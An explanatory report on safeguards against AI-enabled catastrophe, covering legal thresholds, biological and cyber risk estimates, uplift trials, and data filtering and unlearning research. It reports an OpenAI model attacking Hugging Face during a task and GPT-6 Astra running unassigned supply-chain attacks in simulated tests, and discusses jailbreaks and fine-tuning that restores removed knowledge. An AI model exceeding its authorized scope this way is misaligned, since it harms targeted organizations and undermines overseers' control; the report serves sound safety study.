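# Safeguards against AI-enabled catastrophe and why developers may under-invest in them

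## What counts as a catastrophe and what counts as a safeguard

An AI-enabled catastrophe is an event of mass death or comparable damage that an AI system materially helps cause, either because people misuse the system or because it takes actions nobody authorized. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of such an event without giving up the AI system entirely. The main concern is general-purpose models, which write text and code, answer scientific questions and increasingly operate other software. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable of these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

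Many of these companies have a safety framework, a published set of rules that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. Whether developers spend enough on safeguards is disputed, and depends partly on what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

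### The thresholds in use

California law and OpenAI's internal rules define catastrophe very differently. Under California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires their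 developers to publish and report certain safety information.

Legislators chose the figure of 50, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes another version of the bill that set the threshold at 100 people. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion for New York's RAISE Act.

OpenAI set its own threshold much higher than California's. Under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the threshold is at least 40 times California's in people and 200 times in money. OpenAI says the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and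 that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company complies with Californian and European law, uses California's figures of 50 fatalities and $1 billion but leaves out the serious injuries that count under the statute. It also allows the Preparedness Framework to use a different definition. In August 2026 OpenAI was looking to revise the Preparedness Framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, so the higher threshold may change.

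California's threshold is the more useful minimum for calling something a catastrophe. It has legal force, and harm on OpenAI's scale will normally meet it too, provided the harm comes in one incident. That condition excludes a lot. Cybercrime, for example, can cause many billions of dollars in damage over a year while hardly any single incident comes near the threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide damage, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 859,532 complaints that the FBI's internet crime centre received in 2024 totalled $16.6 billion in reported losses, an average of roughly $19,000 each.

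### Three routes to catastrophe

AI could help a person who wants to kill with biological or chemical weapons but lacks the skill. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI than with other tools such as the internet. OpenAI's framework rates a model's capability "High" if it gives novices (anyone with basic relevant training) meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The rating is "Critical" if the model enables an expert to develop a dangerous new agent, or can run the whole process of engineering and synthesis through connected equipment without human intervention. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This does not mean that testing showed the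 models did help. OpenAI's planning gives nuclear weapons less attention, partly because a builder would still need fissile material and specialized equipment, and partly because outsiders cannot study the risk fully without classified information.

Cyberattack is the second route. A model could find flaws in the software that runs industrial or military systems, write code to exploit them and carry out the attack. Such an attack proceeds in phases, and Anterola and colleagues model its chance of success as the product of the chances at each phase, so small improvements compound. For illustration, a five-phase attack with an 80 percent chance of success at each phase would succeed about 33 percent of the time, while one with a 95 percent chance at each phase would succeed about 77 percent of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its Critical cyber level for the first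 time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as able, given suitable tools and access, to discover previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. On a plain reading, the cyber clause of the Californian definition covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Unlike OpenAI's thresholds, it would therefore exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal closely directs the model.

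The third route needs no human attacker, because an AI agent may take a step towards its goal that nobody authorized. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting to complete a task. Unauthorized attacks on real organizations therefore do happen, but this incident is not enough to establish how often they would reach the scale of a catastrophe. The routes can also overlap, since an agent outside human control may do its damage by cyberattack.

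OpenAI's frameworks also cover two subjects that are not separate routes in this sense. The first is AI systems that speed up AI research, which OpenAI tracks because faster progress could outpace oversight of every other danger. The second is harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

### From training run to user

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Bengio and colleagues divide its production into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model has learned the patterns in that data. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by showing it examples of good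 answers, or by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. They then build a system around the model, with a chat window, web access and often a filter for harmful requests. Finally, they deploy the system and monitor how people use it.

Developers can add safeguards at each stage. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, put filters around it, or check who its users are. Some protection has to come before release, because an agent can do harm inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out containment in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, then tests and close monitoring once staff use the model internally, and protection against misuse once the public uses it.

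How many of these measures still work depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that keeps the weights private runs the model on its own computers, sees the requests and can cut off a user. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The download doesn't include the filters around the original service, and a user can train the model to stop refusing requests. Anterola and colleagues express the difference as a multiplier on expected harm, which is 1 for access through a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights.

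### Capability, willingness and access

A model can contribute to a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. It must have the capability, meaning that its weights encode the relevant knowledge or skill. It must have the willingness, which here means how readily its trained behaviour produces the harmful help or action and implies nothing about wishes or feelings. And somebody must have access to it. For an agent, access also includes the tools, networks and accounts that the agent can reach. A model may be able to explain how to culture a virus but refuse to do so. A jailbreak, an input that defeats the refusal, changes the model's willingness but not its capability.

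The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts the measures against biological misuse in a similar way. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) separates limits on capability, training of behaviour, detection, access control and support for defences in wider society. Detection fits under access, since a filter decides which answers reach the user. Extended to the cyber and agent routes, the scheme looks like this:

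| What the safeguard limits | Examples | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Filtering dangerous biology out of training data; "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training | Useful and harmful knowledge overlap; a little further training can restore erased knowledge |
| Willingness | Training the model to refuse harmful requests and to stay within its instructions | Jailbreaks; further training by users |
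| Access | Classifiers (separate programs that block or flag dangerous requests and answers); identity checks; sandboxes for agents; protection of the weights against theft | Attackers split a request into harmless-looking parts; filters also block legitimate researchers |
| Events outside the model | Checks by DNA suppliers on orders and customers; vaccines; repair of software flaws | Success depends on parties that the developer does not control |

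The outside measures matter most once a dangerous capability has spread, because they work regardless of which model the attacker used. They can also limit the size of a disaster already under way, while most measures around the model can only prevent one.

The Forum's case for combining layers depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose two safeguards each stop 90 percent of attempts. If their failures are unrelated, 1 percent of attempts get past both. If every attempt that gets past one also gets past the other, 10 percent get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of protection until someone has tested them together.

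### Two hard cases

The Frontier Model Forum notes that what an AI model learns about biological sequences and pathogens supports vaccine development but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. People in the field call such knowledge dual-use.

Whether the assistant contributes materially to an attack depends on what help is available without it. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model), so reciting a textbook does not count. Patiently helping someone work out why an experiment failed might well count, because no textbook offers that. A filter that removes most of virology makes an attack less likely, but it may also delay the vaccine that would have contained an outbreak. The filter is a safeguard only if it reduces expected catastrophic harm on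 balance. Its effect on ordinary medicine should be counted separately, as a drawback. Vetted access, which reserves sensitive help for users whose identity and purpose someone has checked, is meant to preserve the benefits of that help while giving up less protection.

The other hard case is a safeguard that only moves attackers to another company's model. Suppose ten would-be attackers turn to a guarded model and its safeguard stops eight. If six of the eight switch to an unguarded model that serves them equally well, the safeguard has prevented two attempts. If all eight switched, it would have prevented none and would not count as a safeguard under the definition above, however well it performed in the company's own tests. In practice, the substitute may be worse or may arrive a year later, in which case the safeguard has made attacks harder or delayed them.

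Developers recognize the problem. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's statement that its framework protects society effectively only if other organizations provide similar protection. They add that OpenAI considers the behaviour of other actors when it assesses risk. But if every developer measures its model against its rivals' models, each can conclude that its own adds no risk, even though together they have made the attack possible. California's exclusion avoids this by leaving other foundation models out of the comparison, and OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological help has much the same effect.

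### The under-investment claim

Expected harm is the sum of each possible catastrophe's probability times its damage. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues write it as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm of a success, counting only the harm that AI adds. A safeguard can lower any of these three factors. Developers spend the right amount on safeguards when one more dollar, put to its best use, would reduce society's expected harm by exactly one dollar, and they under-invest if they stop while it would still reduce harm by more than that. Spending here includes every cost to society, such as staff, computing power, delayed releases and the value of legitimate work that a filter blocks.

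A developer can spend a lot on effective safeguards and still under-invest. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first $100 million a year removes $5 billion of expected harm, the next $100 million removes $300 million, and a third $100 million removes $60 million. A developer that stops after the first $100 million under-invests, because spending another $100 million would remove $300 million of expected harm. A developer that spends all $300 million overspends on the last $100 million.

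High spending on safeguards does not refute the claim that developers under-invest in them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. That is a substantial burden, but the figure does not show what a further percent would achieve. A large residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, does not prove the claim either, because there may be no affordable way to reduce it.

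When one company acts alone, the attackers it turns away may go to a competitor. Because of this displacement, its next dollar spent on safeguards may save society less than a dollar, while the same dollar from every developer at once could save far more. The industry as a whole can therefore be under-investing even if no single company is. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders made a related argument for common standards. They acknowledged that the company's pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 hurt the company competitively, and said that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind. Their statements are evidence of pressure to spend less, but they don't show how much the next dollar would save.

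## How large the risk is

A capability test does not directly measure the likelihood of a catastrophe. If a trial found that an AI system enabled one more science graduate in ten to make a dangerous virus, the added risk would still depend on how many people want to start an epidemic and what else would stop them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that for one kind of attack, such a system without safeguards would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, with a very wide margin of error. The one sizeable laboratory trial so far measured much less help from AI than his scenario assumes.

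### From a test result to expected deaths

Righetti, who works at the research organization GovAI, considers the risk that "lone wolf" attackers engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. These attackers are groups of one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, so he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

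In his main scenario, which is hypothetical, a randomized trial shows that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. AI also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges marks 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

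The model multiplies six numbers:

- **A**, the people with a given level of education who could pay for the equipment. Degree statistics and wealth surveys make this one of the firmer numbers.
- **L**, the share who could make the virus in a working laboratory. The experts whom Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, others that most novices could manage with online resources.
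- **O**, the share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles such as detection by the police.
- **R**, the share who would spend at least a month of a given year trying. For science graduates he settles on 0.03 per million, between a rate based on known biological plots (about 0.01) and one based on plots against US presidents (about 0.1).
- **E**, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which he puts at about 20 percent.
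- **D**, the deaths if it does, about 2.5 million, which he bases on natural epidemics.

The first four differ between groups of people. The last row of the table multiplies them.

| Today → with AI help | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
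| O: would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per year (A × L × O × R) | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

Together, the groups account for 0.0087 releases a year today and 0.0688 with AI help. With a 20 percent chance that a release causes an epidemic, the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.17 percent today and 1.4 percent with AI help.

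Righetti's tables label row O as the share "caught or stopped", but his text defines it as the share who succeed. Only the text's definition fits his reasoning that PhDs should get the higher figure because they can give more plausible reasons for what they are doing. Taking the label literally would give 2.4 percent a year for the AI scenario.

His published results, 0.15 and 1.05 percent, are slightly lower than the products above. He gave each number a range, drew random combinations from the ranges 100,000 times, and reported the median outcome. When ranges are lopsided, the median of a sum differs from the sum of the medians. Some of the tabulated values are also above the middle of their range. For instance, the 1 percent laboratory success rate for science graduates has a range of 0.1 to 4 percent, whose middle on a logarithmic scale is about 0.6 percent. His detailed tables use 26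 percent instead of 33 in row O, which lowers the products to 0.16 and 1.1 percent.

Median expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value used by the US emergency agency FEMA, the additional 12,000 deaths represent a loss of about $100 billion a year, excluding illness and economic disruption. In most years nobody would die, because the scenario amounts to one such epidemic about every 95 years, compared with one every 670 years at the baseline.

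The 90 percent interval for the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and 0.15 to 13 percent for the chance of an epidemic. The range extends much further above the median than below it, so the mean is higher than the median. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about four times the median, and the added damage would average around $400 billion a year. The mean is the better figure for weighing costs against benefits, but it depends heavily on the small chance of a very large epidemic, which is the least certain part of the estimate.

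### What drives the estimate

Of the numbers that change, the hypothetical trial would measure only the laboratory success rate of science graduates. Raising that rate alone from 1 to 11 percent gives about 0.6 percent a year on the point values. The rest of the increase to 1.4 percent comes from Righetti's judgement that AI would also help PhDs and people without science degrees, and that more people would try once success looked more likely. Without the assumption that more people would try, the result is about 0.8 percent. Passing the test on attack plans does not change row O, because he assumes that the lower average ability of the people who now reach that stage roughly cancels out the help from AI.

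AI help also changes who the likely attackers are. On these figures, PhDs account for about 70 percent of the risk today, while science graduates account for about 63 percent in the scenario. AI would have to help those graduates make progress quickly, because most would soon give up. Righetti estimates that of the attackers willing to put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year.

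In a more severe scenario, AI or other tools also help attackers identify a virus likely to cause a pandemic. He raises the chance of an epidemic after a release to 30 percent and the death toll to 10 million, and gets a median of 52,000 expected deaths a year. Most of the increase in expected deaths comes from the higher death toll, since the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 percent.

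Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate was that AI raises the probability of the main scenario from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The experts alone estimated a smaller rise in deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000, and that increase of 2,000 is a sixth of Righetti's figure. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, so any agreement with him is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

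### What experiments have measured

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the kind of trial that the model requires, though with simpler tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus large language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Of those with the language models, 5.2 percent completed all three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone.

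If the groups were of nearly equal size, those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95 percent interval for the effect of the models runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but a 10-point gain, as in Righetti's scenario, looks unlikely for these tasks and models. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for individual tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no effect.

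A study from the same month had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

Both results can be right, because answering a question about an experiment differs from carrying it out. In the laboratory, a novice has to handle the equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Some participants lost time to wrong answers from the models. Even in the computer study, novices working with a model scored lower than the model alone, which suggests they failed to use some of what it offered. The laboratory trial is the better guide for estimating L. The computer study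 comes closer to measuring what knowledge is available, and that knowledge would matter more if laboratory work became easier or more automated.

The laboratory result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12 percent success without the models and 27 percent with them. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 percent without and 40 percent with, and superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 percent without and 16 percent with.

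Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After the forecasters saw the trial results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a later trial where the success rate was 25 percent with the models and 5 percent without them, they put the chance at 0.7 percent, a little over twice their original estimate. Righetti's model produces a sevenfold increase from a smaller gain. The two increases aren't directly comparable, because the forecasters also counted laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which helping novices would barely affect. Still, the forecasters evidently think laboratory skill is one of several obstacles.

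All of this concerns models from mid-2025, and no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have come out by early October 2026. The forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to show a success rate with AI help of 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

There also seems to be no laboratory trial of AI help for trained biologists, though they make up most of Righetti's baseline. The evidence on them comes from written exercises. In one, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, PhD-level biologists wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but none of the plans was fully workable.

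In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards a later model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it concluded that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Righetti's model does not cover well-resourced groups, so his figures cannot be used to estimate how much risk this uplift adds.

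### Why attacks are rare

Many people who work in biosecurity think estimates like these start from the wrong premise. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed practitioners with decades of laboratory experience, who consider biological weapons hard to make and poor as weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and can't easily protect their own side without giving the plan away. Bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable, and AI makes them easier to plan too. If the practitioners are right, better AI won't necessarily make biological weapons more attractive relative to the alternatives.

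The historical record partly supports them. By Olvera's count, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, so a shortage of skill can't be the only reason attacks are rare, and hardly anyone with the skill wants to carry one out.

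But Righetti already assumes in his model that motive is extremely rare. He estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack today, and that together they would cause roughly one release a century. At that rate, the chance of going 40 years without a release is about two in three. A clean record is therefore likely under his baseline, but it would also be unsurprising if the true risk were ten times lower.

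The number of capable people is a more serious difficulty. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organization RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague estimated 40 to 70, assuming that few people have the necessary know-how and fewer still have long unsupervised access to a laboratory. Righetti multiplies the number of American PhDs by 3.5 to estimate the worldwide total. Doing the same with Montague's upper figure gives about 245 people, compared with Righetti's 89,000, and would reduce the baseline risk more than 300-fold. The comparison is rough because Righetti also counts people who would equip a laboratory at home.

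AI could still raise the risk, depending on what has kept the count low. If attackers have mainly lacked skill, AI that supplied it would multiply a small risk by a large factor, but if they have lacked motive or access to a laboratory, the same AI would change little. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as fearing that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people abilities that until now only specialists have had and few of them have wanted to use. Poor planning can also hold attackers back. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult had made enough sarin to kill far more than the 14 people who died on the Tokyo subway, but released it badly. A language model might help correct such planning failures without teaching anyone laboratory technique, and evaluators have studied these failures less.

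The complaint that the evidence is thin was stronger two years ago. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. The earliest studies did not compare using a model with using the internet. Two later ones found no statistically significant benefit, and Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge it. Those studies used models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Peppin and colleagues also objected that access to information is only an early step towards an attack. Active Site's trial has since addressed part of that objection, and its result was closer to the sceptics' expectations than to those of most forecasters.

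### Cyber risk

Cyberattacks are common and leave records, which ought to make the risk easier to estimate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method they have applied mainly to cyber risk. They break representative attacks down into the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, much as Anterola and colleagues do. They first estimate these numbers for attackers with little or no AI. Experts then judge how much a given score on a capability test would change each number, and a simulation combines their answers into a statement such as "a 10 percent chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year". The link from test score to harm is again the weak point. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on actual damage traceable to AI, so they cannot yet check the models against events.

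AI capability is rising quickly. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It calculated that, on a scale kept by the research organization METR, the length of task that models can complete 80 percent of the time doubles about every 4.2 months. If this continues, that length will grow roughly sevenfold a year.

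The institute later tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs by tampering with software the victims rely on, which is called a supply-chain attack. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs. The test is relevant to two of the routes to catastrophe, since such an attack requires both the skill to break in and a readiness to go beyond instructions. The percentages don't carry over to the version that customers use, because the institute had removed a safeguard and the targets were simulated.

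OpenAI's cyber capability ratings rose too. In February 2026 it treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution, and about seven months later it rated Astra Critical. To turn the Critical rating into an annual risk, someone would have to estimate how many capable attackers will get to use the model's full abilities, how often defenders will stop them, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Statistics on ordinary cybercrime are a poor guide to that damage because they include little about rare attacks that disable a power grid.

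Experts do not agree on how to fill such gaps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on good practice, even though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" methods. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model. Jackson and colleagues therefore call for independent evaluation and institutions that keep the estimates up to date. Even so, a regulator might struggle to apply a numerical limit. Righetti's main scenario, for example, has an interval from 0.15 to 13 percent, so it could fall on either side of a limit set at a 1 percent chance of an epidemic per year.

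## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of models

No jailbreak could get a model that had never learned virology to guide someone through growing a virus. Several research groups have tried to build models that lack this kind of dangerous knowledge. The work matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove the filters and refusals and nobody can recall the copies, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves.

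Developers can filter hazardous documents out of the training data, train the knowledge out of the model afterwards (unlearning), or direct the knowledge during training into a set of weights that they later delete. None of these methods is permanent, because anyone who has the model's weights can train it further on the missing subject (fine-tuning). Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance, which is how much fine-tuning it takes to make the model as capable in that subject as one that never had the safeguard.

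### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a detailed public test of filtering by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. The search caught 8.42 percent of the documents. These could go to a small classifier, which judged what each was about, but the strictest version of the filter skipped this step and removed them all. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

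The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 percent on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model cannot compare the options, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

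Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared models trained with and without them. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent, filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a frontier model. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work. When they added a second classifier, the one that had done best on artificial test documents, the filter no longer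 worked and the model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly. A developer may therefore not know how good its filter is until it has paid to train a model on the filtered data.

Two studies from 2026 looked at what happens as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep medical knowledge out of them, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page on farming could lose one sentence about disease and keep the rest. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, which is closely related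 to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on less related subjects.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing subjects that included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They also found that filtering has more effect on larger models. They suspect that small models improve on any kind of text mostly by getting better at general language, which they can learn from the remaining data, while larger models' improvement depends more on the specialist knowledge that was filtered out. They did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and frontier models are far bigger.

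### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it is much cheaper than training a new one. In a widely used method, representation misdirection, the developer continues training the model on both hazardous and ordinary text. Updates on the hazardous text push the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it uses to compute its output) towards a random pattern, while updates on the ordinary text keep the activations as they were. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original pattern.

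In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody altered the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology, filtering remained effective more than ten times as long. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but did not weaken filtering. A company that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own documents might therefore accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking is probably easier to undo because unlearning mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place.

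Filtering's advantage is sometimes smaller. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing representation misdirection, while undoing their best token filter took 13 times as many.

Suppressing a model's knowledge of a subject during pre-training may work better than doing so afterwards. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. At about 1 billion parameters, restoring the lost ability took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But 2 million tokens is still only about 0.01 percent of the pre-training total, and the method also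 made the model worse at biology, though much less than at medicine.

### Steering knowledge into parameters that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes in both directions. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, only 44 percent of what O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged was really hazardous, at a setting that caught 98 percent of the hazardous material. A developer that wants to lose less harmless text has to let more of the harmful text through. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tried to make such errors matter less with a method called selective gradient masking:

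1. Reserve a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. In their main test this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer.
2. When the model trains on text labelled hazardous, compute the updates as usual but apply them only to the reserved part.
3. When it trains on text labelled safe, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
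4. Let text with an uncertain label update everything.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

The method tolerates labelling errors because, once the reserved part has begun to specialize in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates the same part (step 4). The researchers deleted Spanish from a small bilingual model whose training data included 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish. The rest of the network learned only as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would from about 1 million.

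They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and deleted its knowledge of biology. The model knew less biology than one trained without the biology articles, and more about medicine, chemistry and the environment than one trained without articles on those subjects as well. It needed 5 to 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after the stricter filter, while 50 were enough after representation misdirection. So the method improved on filtering by preserving more ordinary knowledge, not by resisting tampering better. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

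Roland and colleagues extended the idea by adding a separate removable module for each hazardous subject. A company could then train one model and switch on the virology module only for vetted biologists. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version. When half of the training data had no labels, the modular model with a subject switched off contained as much knowledge of that subject as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for the filtered model.

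Many modern models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks called experts. Shilov and colleagues did not test such a model, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts gradient masking to the design. Its method moves hazardous knowledge that a trained model already has into designated experts, which the developer can then remove.

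### Biological design models

Some of the models that worry biosecurity researchers are trained on DNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary language. They help scientists design new sequences and usually come with open weights. Developers already exclude data from some of these models. The training data of Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and that of ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

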